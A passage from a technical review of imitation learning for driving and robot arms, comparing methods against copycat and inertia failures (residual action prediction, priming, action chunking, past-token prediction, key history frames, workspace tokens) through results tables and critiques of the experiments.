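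| Priming | 49.3 ± 3.6 | 39.4 ± 5.0 | 12.0 ± 1.9 |
| Residual action prediction | 52.0 ± 2.3 | 25.0 ± 5.4 | 23.3 ± 7.6 |

Both designs did better than keyframe weighting, the adversary and even DAgger. Their success rates are too close to rank them, but they fail in different ways. Priming nearly eliminated the extra timeouts that come with a history, but its cars crashed more often than plain cloning's. Some of these extra crashes may occur because a car that keeps moving has more opportunities to hit something. Residual action prediction had the fewest collisions but about twice as many timeouts as priming.

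The third row of the table makes priming's result less impressive. Averaging the outputs of the plain and single-image policies, with no new training method, matched keyframe weighting. Priming still beat this averaged policy by about eight episodes, but much of its advantage over plain cloning may come from giving more influence to a policy whose input does not show its past motion.

Priming's advantage is also smaller in lighter traffic. In an empty town, priming timed out in 8.6 episodes and keyframe weighting in 9.3, and both rarely crashed. In regular traffic, priming succeeded in 81.1 episodes, residual action prediction in 78.1 and keyframe weighting in 74.4.

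Chuang and colleagues also tested their design in unfamiliar conditions. In the new town with regular traffic, it completed 40.7 episodes, compared with 33.3 for keyframe weighting, 27.0 for plain cloning and 21.3 for the adversarial method. In dense traffic there, it completed 25.7, compared with 16.3, 15.3 and 8.3 for the other methods in the same order. It also had the highest success in new weather.

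### Tests of the mechanism

Both papers report results from the test described earlier, in which copies of the current image replace the past ones and make a moving car appear stationary. With residual action prediction, the policy switched to stopping in 16.18% of frames, compared with 40.88% for plain cloning. With priming, the figures were 27.89% and 66.43%. The baselines differ too much to compare the two methods directly, but each method reduced the rate to about 40% of its baseline.

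A low rate on this test does not show that a policy drives well. A single-image policy would never switch, because it does not receive the replaced images, yet it completed only 13 episodes. Chuang and colleagues also measured how often each policy went through an intersection on green, and report 66.3% for their method, 42.1% for keyframe weighting and 30.6% for plain cloning.

Their ablations, which change one part of the design at a time, support the two-branch structure more clearly than the residual target:

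| Version of the residual design | Success |
|---|---:|
| Full design | 52.0 ± 2.3 |
| Memory branch predicts the current action | 41.3 ± 1.9 |
| Memory branch predicts the previous action | 47.0 ± 5.1 |
| No stop-gradient | 45.0 ± 5.3 |
| Both branches receive the history, plain cloning | 23.7 ± 3.1 |

The third row is hard to reconcile with the proposed mechanism. Training the memory branch to predict the previous action should fill its features with the information the design is meant to exclude. Yet this version succeeded more often than keyframe weighting. With only three training runs, its gap from the full design could be chance. The last row shows that a larger network with two branches does not help by itself. Perhaps much of the benefit comes from limiting the policy branch's own input to the current image.

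When Chuang and colleagues used the memory branch alone to drive, adding its predicted change to the car's previous action, the car failed every episode. They attribute this to missing information about the scene. Errors in such a controller also persist. If it misses the moment when a light turns green, the correct change in later frames is zero, so the car stays stopped.

*Fighting Fire with Fire* tested a version in which the first estimate comes from the history and the main network receives only the current image. Successful episodes fell to 31.7 and timeouts rose to 40.0, slightly worse than plain cloning. The main network evidently relies on the estimate, so the estimate has to come from an input that does not reveal the last action.

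### Results on simulated robots

Chuang and colleagues tested MuJoCo robots with two images as input. Their baseline figures for the first three robots in the table match those in the 2021 keyframe paper.

| Robot | Plain cloning | Keyframe weighting | Residual action prediction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper | 740 | 951 | 894 |
| Walker2d | 614 | 769 | 800 |
| HalfCheetah | 615 | 819 | 914 |
| Ant | 746 | 790 | 860 |
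| Reacher | −81 | −71 | −62 |
| Humanoid | 258 | 294 | 372 |

The residual design improved on plain cloning for all six robots. Its advantage over keyframe weighting is less certain, because several of the differences are within the variation between runs and weighting had the higher average on Hopper. The adversarial method did worse than both on the three robots where Chuang and colleagues included it.

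The tests of priming used numerical readings with noisy velocities, so its rewards are not comparable with those above.

| Policy | Hopper | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single observation | 589 | 4198 | 489 |
| History, plain cloning | 628 | 2922 | 639 |
| Average of the two policies above | 504 | 4659 | 729 |
| Adversary | 831 | 3727 | 1148 |
| Keyframe weighting | 696 | 2930 | 1062 |
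| Priming | 1124 | 4798 | 1448 |
| DAgger, 8,000 labels | 2383 | 4097 | 1842 |

Priming earned the highest reward of any method that used only recordings, but on Ant it barely beat the simple average. On Hopper, DAgger earned more than twice as much as priming, so a better first estimate did not fix most of the difficulty there.

### When the last action is needed

Sometimes a policy should continue what it was doing even though the current image no longer shows why. Suppose the pedestrian in the earlier example walks behind a parked van. The expert keeps braking, but the road now looks empty.

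Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 100 recorded frames show this view. In 90 of them nobody is behind the van and the expert keeps driving. In the other 10 the expert is holding the brake for the hidden pedestrian. The expert repeats its previous action in all 100 frames, so the residual is always zero and the memory branch can predict it without recording the pedestrian. If the branch's features omit both the pedestrian and the braking, the policy branch cannot distinguish the two cases and applies throttle. The design can therefore lose the reason for an action once the expert holds that action steady, even though Chuang and colleagues give hidden objects as one of the main reasons to use a history.

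The speed term in the memory branch's loss may prevent this in CARLA. A braking car is slower than one that keeps driving, so features that predict speed will probably distinguish the two cases. But the same features also indicate when the car is stationary, which is the cue behind the inertia problem. This may be one reason timeouts remained common. Chuang and colleagues did not vary the speed term in their ablations, and their robot policies do not have one.

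The target-conditioned adversary permits more in principle, because Wen and colleagues do not penalize the embedding for recording that braking is correct now.

Priming keeps the whole history available to the main network, and *Fighting Fire with Fire* justifies this with the example of a hidden pedestrian. However, the main network may rely too heavily on the first estimate. In the van example, that estimate favors throttle, and the main network has to learn from only 10 frames when to override it. When the researchers finished training the first network before starting the main one, collisions rose from 39.4 to 43.4 and timeouts fell from 12.0 to 9.8. They suggest that the main network had learned to copy the estimate. The changes are small compared with the variation between runs, but their direction fits this explanation.

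Many maneuvers do not depend on memory in this way. Once a car has begun to steer around an obstacle, its new position and heading are usually visible in the current image. NoCrash does not count crashes with hidden road users separately, so we cannot tell from the residual design's low collision rate whether it forgets them. A direct test would hide a pedestrian after the car has started braking and measure how long the car keeps braking.

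### Later comparisons and a related planner

The CARLA results for both designs come from overlapping groups of researchers. Seo and colleagues later used residual action prediction, which Chuang and colleagues designed for raw images, as a baseline for PALR. They report that PALR significantly outperformed earlier related methods, but their tests did not use raw images. *Fighting Fire with Fire* also applied priming to image classification, using photographs of animals against unfamiliar backgrounds. Priming with an estimate based on the foreground raised accuracy from 42.61% to 49.00%, although a classifier given only the foreground reached 47.54%.

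*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes recent work as mostly data augmentation and added penalties, and gives ChauffeurNet's dropout and PALR as examples. Changing the network has therefore not become the standard remedy.

*ResAD* (2025), a driving planner, also predicts a residual. It extends the car's current velocity in a straight line to produce a reference path, then predicts how the expert's path differs from it. This is meant to concentrate learning on the driver's decisions. The planner adds its prediction to the reference path, whereas Chuang and colleagues discard the predicted residual and keep only the features. For a stopped car, the reference path is a single point, so a prediction of zero keeps the car where it is. During a long wait at a red light, zero is also correct in almost every recorded frame, which is the same imbalance that causes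 inertia in ordinary cloning. *ResAD* also varies the reference path at random to generate several candidate paths. This could give a stopped car a candidate that moves, but the planner would still have to choose it when the light turns green.

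## Robot arms that predict blocks of actions, including past ones

Residual action prediction and priming keep the usual goal of predicting the expert's next action. Many recent robot-arm policies instead predict an action chunk, a block of several future actions, and carry out some or all of it before predicting another. Repeating the last action may predict the next one well, but it predicts the next 50 poorly. Some of these policies also learn to predict their own past actions, which seems to encourage what the adversary and PALR are meant to prevent.

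### How chunk length changes the cost of copying

In the earlier traffic-light example, the expert's action switches with probability 0.005 per frame and the camera misreads the light 3% of the time. The table gives the share of wrong predictions for three ways of filling a chunk. The countdown in the last column shows when the light will change, and the policy misreads it 3% of the time too.

| Actions in the chunk | Repeat the last action | Follow the current light | Follow the light and a countdown |
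|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 10.9% | 12.9% | 3.0% |

Copying gets much worse as the chunk grows. But without the countdown, following the light also gets worse, and copying still has the lower loss. A longer chunk therefore discourages copying only if the scene shows what the expert will do later. This is probably more common for a robot arm than for a car at a red light, because the position of a cup largely determines when the arm must slow down and the gripper must close.

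Predicting more actions also leaves the best prediction of the next one unchanged. A network with unlimited data could copy the start of each chunk from past actions and use the scene only for the rest. Chunking can still help if the features the network learns for later actions also improve its predictions of earlier ones, much as ChauffeurNet's dropout relies on shared weights. It can also help because the robot carries out some of the later actions before it chooses again.

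### Pauses in demonstrations

In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) borrowed action chunking from psychology and applied it to ALOHA, a two-armed robot that a person controls by moving a smaller pair of arms. Their policy, ACT, receives only the current camera images and joint positions and predicts the next $k$ target joint positions. They expected chunking to limit compounding errors, since the robot makes fewer separate decisions, and to help with pauses in the demonstrations.

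Suppose the operator always pauses for one second at the same point. ALOHA records 50 steps per second, so the pause produces 50 nearly identical observations, and only the last one comes with an action that moves the arm. A policy that predicts one action at a time will learn to stay still at that point and will never start moving again. This is the inertia problem in a robot arm, where the joint positions take the place of the speed reading.

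A policy that predicts a chunk of actions also predicts what happens after the pause. At a random moment in the 50-step pause, the $j$-th action of the chunk belongs to the movement afterwards with probability $j/50$. If the policy chooses the more common option at each position, it stays still for 25 steps and then moves. A robot that executes the whole chunk therefore escapes the pause only if the chunk is longer than 25 actions. Zhao and colleagues point out that chunking lets the policy escape without using the history that causes causal confusion.

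Zhao and colleagues tested chunk length on two simulated tasks, using both scripted and human demonstrations for each. Average success rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100 actions, or two seconds of movement. They saw a similar trend when they added chunks to two other imitation methods.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pauses. Single-action policies succeeded an average of 1% of the time over four settings, so they can't have exceeded 4% in any of them, even with scripted demonstrations, which presumably contain no human hesitation. Compounding errors are a likely cause there. Zhao and colleagues report that robots running earlier methods could pause indefinitely in certain states, but not how often this happened at each chunk length.

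Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) make the same argument about pauses in *Diffusion Policy*. Their method learns to remove noise added to recorded action sequences. To act, it starts with random numbers and gradually denoises them into a plausible sequence of actions. It therefore samples one action sequence the expert might take, whereas a policy that minimises squared error outputs the average of those sequences.

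According to Chi and colleagues, single-step policies easily overfit to pauses. Two earlier methods, BC-RNN and IBC, often got stuck on real robots unless the researchers removed idle stretches from the training data, though the paper gives no rates for this comparison. When a real robot pushed a T-shaped block in a separate test, BC-RNN got stuck near the block in 8 of 20 runs, but the researchers attribute failures at that stage mainly to the many possible ways of continuing. Neither 2023 paper directly measures how much chunking reduces copying.

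### Chunks of 10 and chunks of 50

In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test. A simulated robot had to enter the password 1112134 on nine buttons whose positions changed every episode. The current image did not show how many digits the robot had entered, so the policy also received images from the previous few seconds.

Mark and colleagues trained policies with chunks of 10 and 50 actions, then trained a classifier to predict the number of pressed buttons from each policy's internal features. The classifier did well with both sets of features on expert recordings the policies had not seen. On histories the policies produced themselves, its error was 7.2 times as high with chunks of 10, leaving its accuracy close to chance, and 2.9 times as high with chunks of 50.

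Success also fell sharply with shorter chunks. But chunk length made little difference to a policy that was given the number of pressed buttons directly and so didn't need a history. This suggests that shorter chunks mainly hurt how the policy learned to use the history, rather than making the robot clumsier, as compounding errors might.

A policy trained on chunks of 50 actions also did significantly better than one trained on chunks of 10 when it carried out only the first 10 actions of each chunk. Both policies acted for equally long between decisions, so the advantage must come from what the network learned by predicting longer chunks. This supports the explanation based on shared features.

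The test did not measure whether the policies repeated their last action, and a policy can lose count of the digits for other reasons. The 7.2 and 2.9 figures also come from histories produced by different policies, and the policy with shorter chunks may have reached stranger situations because it was worse at the task. Running both classifiers on the same histories would remove that difference. Even with longer chunks, a substantial gap remained between expert histories and the policy's own, which Mark and colleagues attribute to training data that cover too few of the possible histories.

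### Past-token prediction

Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, extend the chunk backwards as well as forwards. If the policy receives observations from the last $n$ steps and the present, it learns to output

$$\hat a_{t-n}, \ldots, \hat a_{t-1}, \hat a_t, \ldots, \hat a_{t+h}.$$

Predicting the actions before $\hat a_t$ is meant to make the network retain information about the past while it predicts future actions. The robot has already carried out those earlier actions, so predicting them has no direct use for control.

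Training has three stages:

1. Train an image encoder as part of a policy that receives only two frames but predicts a long block of actions.
2. Freeze the encoder and store its output for every frame in the recordings.
3. Train the rest of the policy on long sequences of these stored outputs, with both past and future actions as the target.

Storing the encoder's outputs avoids processing an image again each time it appears in a history. In simulation, this method matched the performance of ordinary training in 20% of the training time. Torne and colleagues justify training the encoder separately with a test on Push-T, a simulated block-pushing task. Predicting past actions only while training the later part of the policy worked as well as predicting them throughout training, but predicting them only while training the encoder worked much worse.

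The table gives percent success rates in simulation, averaged over three training runs. "Regression" policies output a single best estimate instead of a sample. Every policy carried out eight actions at a time, and the long histories contained 16 time steps. The last two tasks require the robot to remember something from earlier in the episode.

| Policy | Push-T | Square | Tool Hang | Transport | Long ALOHA | Long Square | Average |
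|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Diffusion, two frames | 67 | 79 | 51 | 60 | 28 | 12 | 50 |
| Diffusion, long history | 59 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 3 | 17 |
| The same, predicting past actions | 62 | 89 | 75 | 67 | 98 | 93 | 81 |
| Regression, two frames | 64 | 19 | 14 | 48 | 43 | 0 | 31 |
| Regression, long history | 31 | 78 | 40 | 51 | 100 | 89 | 65 |
| The same, predicting past actions | 40 | 74 | 41 | 63 | 99 | 90 | 68 |

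A long history helped diffusion policies a lot when they used past-token prediction, but severely hurt them otherwise. On four real-robot tasks, such as counting two scoops or replacing one mug with another, policies with a long history and past-token prediction had an average success rate of 70%, compared with 15% for policies with almost no history. With a long history but no past-token prediction, success was close to zero on three of the four tasks. Those policies often failed at basic movements such as grasping, so the history hurt even skills that don't require memory.

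### Checking candidates against what the robot did

A policy that predicts past actions can also check its own output while the robot is running. It samples several candidate sequences, each with a past part and a future part. It then chooses the candidate $b$ with the smallest error on the actions that the robot actually carried out:

$$\sum_{\tau=t-n}^{t-1} \left\lVert \hat a^{(b)}_\tau - a_\tau \right\rVert^2.$$

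The idea is that if a candidate gets the past actions wrong, the policy probably used the history incorrectly, so the candidate's plan for the future is less reliable. Using five candidates instead of one raised the success rate by about 5 percentage points on three difficult tasks. Torne and colleagues limited the policies' training time in this test, which left more mistakes for the check to correct.

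The check doesn't test whether the past actions were right. If the robot has begun to reach for the wrong mug, the candidate that best matches its past actions may be one that keeps reaching for that mug, as an expert who wanted it would, and choosing that candidate would be latching. The effect is probably small in most cases, since the images already show where the arm went, but the reported success rates do not separate corrected mistakes from repeated ones.

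### Too much dependence on the past, or too little?

Torne and colleagues developed the method after repeating the 2020 test that predicts each action from earlier ones. They divided the expert's prediction error by the policy's, so a ratio above 1 means that the policy's actions are more predictable than the expert's. (Their main text describes a predictor that uses only the previous action, while the appendix describes one that uses the previous 15.)

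On three simulated tasks, regression policies had ratios above 1, as in the earlier work. Diffusion policies trained without past-token prediction had ratios far below 1, with actions that depended on past ones about 10 to 100 times less strongly than the expert's did. As Torne and colleagues increased the number of past actions in the target from 1 to 8 and then 16, the ratio moved close to the expert's level and the policies succeeded more often. They conclude that diffusion policies have the opposite problem from copycats and make too little use of the past.

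The comparison is not fully symmetrical. As one reviewer of the 2020 paper pointed out, a regression policy averages out the expert's random variation, which makes its actions more predictable even if it never copies. A diffusion policy is supposed to reproduce that variation. If the variation is independent from one step to the next, reproducing it perfectly gives a ratio of about 1, so reproducing the variation cannot explain a ratio of 0.1 or 0.01.

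Switching between plans could explain it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the expert moves either left ($-1$) or right ($+1$) for a whole episode, with random variation of 0.1. The expert's previous action then predicts the next with a squared error of about 0.01. If a policy instead picks left or right at random at every step, its error is about 1.01, and the ratio of the expert's error to the policy's is about 0.01. If it picks only once every eight actions, the ratio is still about 0.04. Each action would look like one of the expert's, but the policy wouldn't keep to one direction for the whole episode.

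*Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (Agarwal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of failure in a diffusion policy with a short history. The robot had to lift a brick to the centre of a table and then return it, but four time steps were not enough to determine which part of the task it was in. The policy switched between movements, which made the arm jitter and sometimes miss the brick or collide with something. That policy lacked the necessary information, whereas Torne and colleagues' policies received a long history and apparently failed to use it. A low ratio could also result from failure, because a robot that has lost track of its task for any reason may move erratically.

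The success rates in the table also count against the idea of opposite failures. A long history raised the regression policies' average success across all six tasks from 31% to 65%, but it should have made them worse if they were harmful copycats. It did so only on Push-T, where the result also varied greatly between training runs. Past-token prediction might be expected to encourage copying, but it did these policies little harm. A ratio above 1 is therefore not enough to show that a policy has a copycat problem.

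### Keeping the past without copying it

The adversary removes information about the previous action, while past-token prediction requires the network to keep it. Both can help because a policy can encode its previous action without repeating it. Keyframe weighting, for example, reduced copying even though the previous action could still be predicted from the policy's features.

The tasks also differ in why a policy needs the past. In the early MuJoCo experiments, a policy needed it mainly to estimate velocity and could discard any other trace of its last action. But a robot that has to return a block to its starting place needs a record of where the block came from, and its own past movements are part of that record, just as the learner's past choices are in the two-box game.

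A diffusion policy trained without past-token prediction still performed poorly when Torne and colleagues added the previous 16 actions to its input. The benefit of past-token prediction must therefore come from how the network learns to process the history, not simply from having the past actions.

Given these results, it is more likely that the two lines of work involve different policies and tasks than that all policies vary along a single scale of dependence on the past, from too little to too much. Past-token prediction also does not address the hidden-variable problem that Ortega and colleagues described. The policy still trains only on the expert's histories, so it has no examples of how to respond after its own wrong guess.

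### A retest with other networks

Agarwal and colleagues question whether diffusion policies generally struggle with long histories. They trained nearly 200 policies, varying the task, amount of data, history length and network design. DiT, the transformer network that Torne and colleagues used, often failed completely, even after Agarwal and colleagues enlarged it and changed other settings to improve its results. A convolutional network called a U-Net, which used attention to select information from the history, succeeded on many of the same tasks. The collapse in the earlier experiments may therefore come partly from the network design.

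They also point out that the original Diffusion Policy already predicted past actions, so past-token prediction was not new in 2025. When they removed it from their U-Net, success with long histories fell on two tasks with the usual amount of data. Removing it made less difference with half as much data. They conclude that the benefit of predicting past actions by itself is unclear.

Torne and colleagues had presented freezing the image encoder as a way to save time and memory, but Agarwal and colleagues found that it also raised success, with or without past-action prediction. The exception was a task in which the robot pushes a block to the centre and back. On the password task, Mark and colleagues found that freezing the encoder lowered success from 55.5% to 43.5%, possibly because their frozen encoder came from a policy that had seen only single images, while Torne and colleagues' encoder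 had learned from pairs of frames.

The run-time check made no significant difference in the retest. On one task, the policy succeeded in 176 of 200 runs with the check and 175 without it, and on Push-T the figures were 190 and 188. These policies already succeeded so often that the check had few mistakes to correct, so the result does not rule out a benefit for weaker policies.

Agarwal and colleagues found that, in a U-Net that handled the history more simply, longer histories improved predictions on held-out recordings but lowered success in closed loop when data were scarce. Wang and colleagues had seen the same pattern in Grand Theft Auto. Copying could explain it, but so could ordinary overfitting and distribution shift, which Agarwal and colleagues favor. They say that nobody has yet tested rigorously how far causal confusion applies to diffusion policies. Their success rates come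 from one training run per setting, so small differences may be chance.

The proposed remedy, which resembles history dropout, varies the length of the history during training so that the policy has to work with both short and long histories. With half the usual data, this brought long-history policies up to the level of the best short-history policy. In that setting, predicting only a few past actions worked better than predicting all of them, but the reverse was true when there was enough data.

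### Slower reactions

A robot that carries out a long chunk does not respond to anything that happens before the chunk ends. For ACT, success dipped slightly when the chunk grew from 100 actions to 200 or 400, which Zhao and colleagues attribute partly to slower reactions and partly to the difficulty of predicting long sequences. Chi and colleagues found that carrying out eight actions at a time was best for most of their tasks, which would take 0.8 seconds at the 10 steps per second of their real block-pushing test. Both groups measured overall success on ordinary tasks. A more direct test of reaction time would be to move an object during a chunk and record how long the robot takes to respond.

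Zhao and colleagues also let ACT predict a new chunk at every step and average all the predictions for the current moment. This makes movement smoother and brings in new observations sooner, but older predictions still influence the arm. With chunks of 100 and equal weights, it takes about one second after a surprise for half of the predictions in the average to be ones made since it happened. Their formula can only depart from equal weights by favoring older predictions, which slows the response further.

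Training on long chunks but carrying out only the first part of each, as in the password test, keeps some of the benefit with a shorter delay. Past-token prediction may further reduce the need to carry out many actions at a time. Torne and colleagues ran policies that carried out one action at a time, with histories of different lengths. Over the five tasks for which they give separate results, average success rose from 27% with two frames to 73% with 16. With 16 frames and eight actions at a time, it was 77%. Carrying out single actions instead of eight at a time lowered success on Transport from 67% to 51% but raised it on Tool Hang from 75% to 82%.

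Running the policy that often takes a lot of computation, because it processes a long history at every step. On real robots, Torne and colleagues therefore went back to chunks of eight actions and, for two of the four tasks, used only a fraction of the past frames. They acknowledge that both choices make the robot slower to react.

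## Keeping only key events in memory: robot tasks that need the past

Suppose a robot has to add two handfuls of marshmallows to a bowl that already holds a few. The current image does not show whether the robot has already added a handful, so it needs memory. But a long observation history can make a policy worse, even at grasping. In 2026 Mark and colleagues proposed Big Picture Policies (BPP), which replace the history with a few key history frames, or past images of events that matter to the task. They argue that long histories do harm mainly because the demonstrations contain too few of the histories a robot encounters when it acts, and that copying is only part of the problem.

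### Too many histories to demonstrate

A history includes many details that make no difference to the task. If a robot tries to grasp marshmallows ten times and each attempt either succeeds or fails, there are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible sequences of results. Differences in timing and arm position multiply that number. But the robot only needs to track whether it has delivered zero, one or two handfuls.

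Demonstrations cover these histories unevenly, because skilled operators make few mistakes. The marshmallow dataset has 250 demonstrations, or 500 handfuls. Suppose, for illustration, that the operator misses 10% of grasps and the robot misses half. The operator would then begin one handful in 1,000 with three misses in a row, and the robot would begin one in eight that way, so the dataset probably contains no example of a history the robot would often face.

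Keyframe weighting, PALR and past-token prediction all change the training loss. Mark and colleagues argue that such remedies help inconsistently because no change to the loss can supply the missing histories. Their experiments also suggest a cause of failure other than copying. On the real robot, the images in the plain history are 3 to 8 seconds apart, while each action lasts a fiftieth of a second. Images that far apart reveal little about the last action, yet adding them lowered success on two of the four tasks.

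### Training the encoder to count

The main evidence for the coverage explanation comes from the simulated password task, in which the robot enters 1112134. Mark and colleagues trained the image encoder to predict how many buttons the robot had pressed, using the correct count from the simulator. If the policy fails because its encoder doesn't capture the relevant part of the history, this extra training should help.

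It raised accuracy on expert runs that the network had not seen. On the policy's own runs, however, accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, where guessing among the seven possible counts would give about 14%. The task score, which is the share of the seven digits that the robot enters correctly, fell from 55.5% to 19.0%. Even 55.5% is below the 57% that a robot would score by pressing 1 seven times.

The result shows that a correct label for the task state is not enough, at least when training adds it this way. It is weaker evidence that histories missing from the training data are the cause. Poor coverage explains why the label might not help, but not why it did so much harm. The encoder may have learned a shortcut to the count, such as the rhythm of the operators' movements, and the extra loss may have strengthened that shortcut. The original encoder's 86% accuracy also shows that a network can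 interpret many histories outside its training data.

A more direct test would keep the network and loss the same and add histories that contain mistakes and recoveries, perhaps collected with DAgger. It would compare the resulting policy with one trained on the same number of extra ordinary demonstrations. The closest experiment in the paper varied the amount of data for a task where a real robot swaps two mugs. The main comparison used 200 demonstrations from a set of 900. Adding more demonstrations made the plain-history policy worse at first, but with enough of them the policy caught up with BPP.

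This supports the view that the amount of data was the limit, although more demonstrations also reduce ordinary overfitting. It also shows that the exponential number of possible histories overstates the difficulty. A few hundred extra demonstrations cover only a tiny fraction of those histories, so the policy must have generalized from similar ones.

### How BPP selects its memories

BPP changes the policy's input and keeps the ordinary imitation loss:

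1. For each task, the researchers write a yes-or-no question that identifies an event, such as whether the robot has just picked up a mug.
2. A vision-language model, Gemini 3 Pro, answers it once per second from the current wrist-camera image and the previous one.
3. When several answers in a row are "yes", BPP keeps only the first frame. If $\phi(o_t)$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the set of key history frames is
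$$\mathcal{K} = \{t : \phi(o_t)=1 \text{ and } \phi(o_{t-1})=0\}.$$
4. During training, the policy receives the current image and the key frames that are at least $\Delta$ old, with $\Delta$ set to 3 seconds. This imitates the delay before the model's answer arrives.
5. When the robot acts, the policy receives every key frame that the model has identified so far.

In the marshmallow example, all 1,024 sequences of grasps should reduce to the current image and a few images of marshmallows falling into the bowl, so a run with six misses looks much like a run with none.

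Mark and colleagues found that a classifier could still determine the task state from BPP's input on the policy's own runs, whereas accuracy fell sharply with plain history and past-token prediction. For the password, this follows almost directly from BPP's design, because BPP adds one image per button press and so the number of images equals the number of presses.

### Four tasks on a real robot

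The researchers compared four policies on a two-armed robot. Besides the mug and marshmallow tasks, the robot had to search six drawers for a set of keys, and to take apart a stack of three colored pieces and rebuild it in the original order. The table gives success rates in percent, except for the stacking puzzle, where it gives the average share of the task completed.

| Policy | Drawers | Marshmallows | Mugs | Puzzle (partial score) | Average |
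|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Current image only | 11.1 | 40.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 14.4 |
| Plain history | 0.0 | 25.0 | 5.0 | 21.0 | 12.8 |
| Past-token prediction | 0.0 | 35.0 | 40.0 | 52.0 | 31.8 |
| Key history frames (BPP) | 33.3 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 56.0 | 53.6 |

BPP and past-token prediction each finished the whole puzzle in only 2 of 18 runs, and the other two policies never did. Counting only complete successes would lower the averages to about 42% for BPP and 22% for past-token prediction. The samples are also small. On the drawer task, BPP found and delivered the keys in 6 of 18 runs, compared with 2 of 18 for the policy given only the current image.

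Without a memory, the robot opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly or pressed the "finished" button after one handful. With plain history, it made different mistakes, including failed grasps and stalling after opening a drawer. On the marshmallow task, it sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, or tried to grasp again when it already held marshmallows. This looks like copying on a larger scale, with the policy replaying the next part of a demonstration whatever the camera shows. Mark and colleagues do not report how often these marshmallow mistakes happened.

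Past-token prediction helped on tasks where the arm's past movements reveal the state of the task, such as the puzzle, where they show which pieces the robot has already moved. But an arm pulls away from a pile of marshmallows in the same way whether or not the gripper caught any, so predicting that movement doesn't teach the policy to distinguish a successful grab from a failed one. On that task, the policy succeeded about as often as the one with no history.

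BPP may also benefit from remembering for longer. The plain history covered the last 12 seconds on the mug and marshmallow tasks, 25 on the drawers and 40 on the puzzle, although the last two tasks can take 90 seconds. The researchers chose windows long enough for a policy that acts well, but if the robot needs several attempts, an important event can drop out of the window, while BPP keeps the image. Testing a plain-history policy with a window as long as the episode would help show how much of the benefit comes from having fewer images and how much from reaching further back.

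### Errors and delays in the memory

BPP depends on someone knowing in advance which events matter and describing them correctly. In the marshmallow task, the model has to output "yes" if the gripper is open above the bowl and was closed before. A gripper that closes and opens without holding a marshmallow also meets that description. In some runs the model classified this as a delivery, and the robot pressed the button too early.

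The model takes 3 to 5 seconds to answer, so the real delay is often longer than the one simulated in training. This rarely mattered, but in some mug runs the robot had to decide where to go soon after picking up the first mug, before the key frame arrived. Replacing the model's selections with the first image of the episode, which contains enough information to solve the task, raised success from 60% to 70%. Most failures came from situations missing from the demonstrations, such as dropping the keys inside a drawer, and choosing better memories cannot teach the policy how to recover from those.

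Training is faster with fewer images. On the drawer task, it took 12.8 hours with BPP, 21.7 with plain history and 10.0 with only the current image.

### Losing the skill instead of the memory

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the marshmallow task on their own robot and report a high success rate with plain history and 100 demonstrations, fewer than half as many as BPP used. Their policy received 92 consecutive time steps and used the U-Net with attention described earlier. As they point out, the robots and surroundings differed, so their result does not overturn the earlier one, but it shows that the task can be learned without selecting key frames.

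The task of pushing a block to the center and back also tested memory separately from skill. When demonstrations were scarce, policies with long histories often failed to complete the pushing, but when they did complete it, they usually returned the block to the side it came from. Forgetting was therefore not their main problem. Unfamiliar histories might still have caused the failures, if they disturb the features that control the arm as well as those that record the past.

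### Using the vision-language model only during training

Dashora, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace Models*, remove the vision-language model from the running robot and train a small network to do its work:

1. One model searches the recordings for key events, and another points to the relevant objects. The image patches at those points form a set $S_t$, which includes past events and objects that matter now.
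2. An encoder reads the whole history up to time $t$ and compresses it into one vector $w_t$, the workspace token. A decoder has to reconstruct $S_t$ from $w_t$ alone.
3. The researchers freeze the encoder and train a diffusion policy on the most recent tokens and the robot's joint state.

The decoder fills up to eight slots. Training pairs each filled slot $j$ with a patch $\sigma(j)$ in $S_t$ and minimizes

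$$\lambda_1 \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_j \lVert \hat p_{t,j} - p_{t,\sigma(j)} \rVert^2 + \lambda_2 L_{\text{active}},$$

where $p$ and $\hat p$ are the true and reconstructed patch features, and $L_{\text{active}}$ penalizes errors about which slots should be in use.

The experiments included three simulated tasks and a real one. The robot had to count five cubes into a bowl where they became invisible, remember which drawer another robot had used, find the balance point of a bar after one failed lift, and divide cubes equally between two boxes too tall to see into. Average success was 91.5% with workspace tokens and 66.8% for the next best policy, which used key history frames. Planning the next action chunk took 49 milliseconds with workspace tokens, about 200 with key history frames and 41 with no long-term memory.

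This result makes the password experiment harder to interpret. Dashora and colleagues also train an encoder on expert histories to recover task-relevant information, much like the approach that failed in that experiment. But their policy receives only the compressed token, while the password experiment added the extra loss to a policy that still had the full history. The new encoder must still work on unfamiliar histories, and its high success suggests that it often does, even though its training data contain no additional histories. So the earlier failure does not rule out every use of a state label.

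The comparison with key frames also has limits. The key-frame policy was modeled on BPP but used a much smaller vision-language model and a different network. Workspace labels benefit from hindsight because they are made with the whole recording available and use the middle frame of an event, while the key-frame policy has to detect events as they happen.

Timing seems to explain part of the gap. The policy still failed in some runs when the key frames were perfectly timed in both training and use. Shifting the frames by small random amounts during training raised success, while large shifts lowered it. Perfect timing had given the policy too narrow a range of inputs, a small version of the coverage problem that key frames are meant to solve.

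Policies with key frames also lost some of their skill. In the drawer task, all their failures were control errors, such as choosing the correct drawer but missing the handle. Failures of the policies with plain history were split evenly between control and memory. The cube task is less clear, because the paper's table lists every failure as a memory error while the text describes missed grasps.

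### Lower error, but not higher success

In *WorldToken*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) keep every step of the history but compress the camera images, joint readings and task description at each step into a single vector. A transformer reads these vectors in order, and a diffusion network produces the actions. They trained versions with different history lengths on 23 simulated kitchen tasks, with 300 demonstrations per task. Ten steps cover about two seconds. The table shows averages over two training runs.

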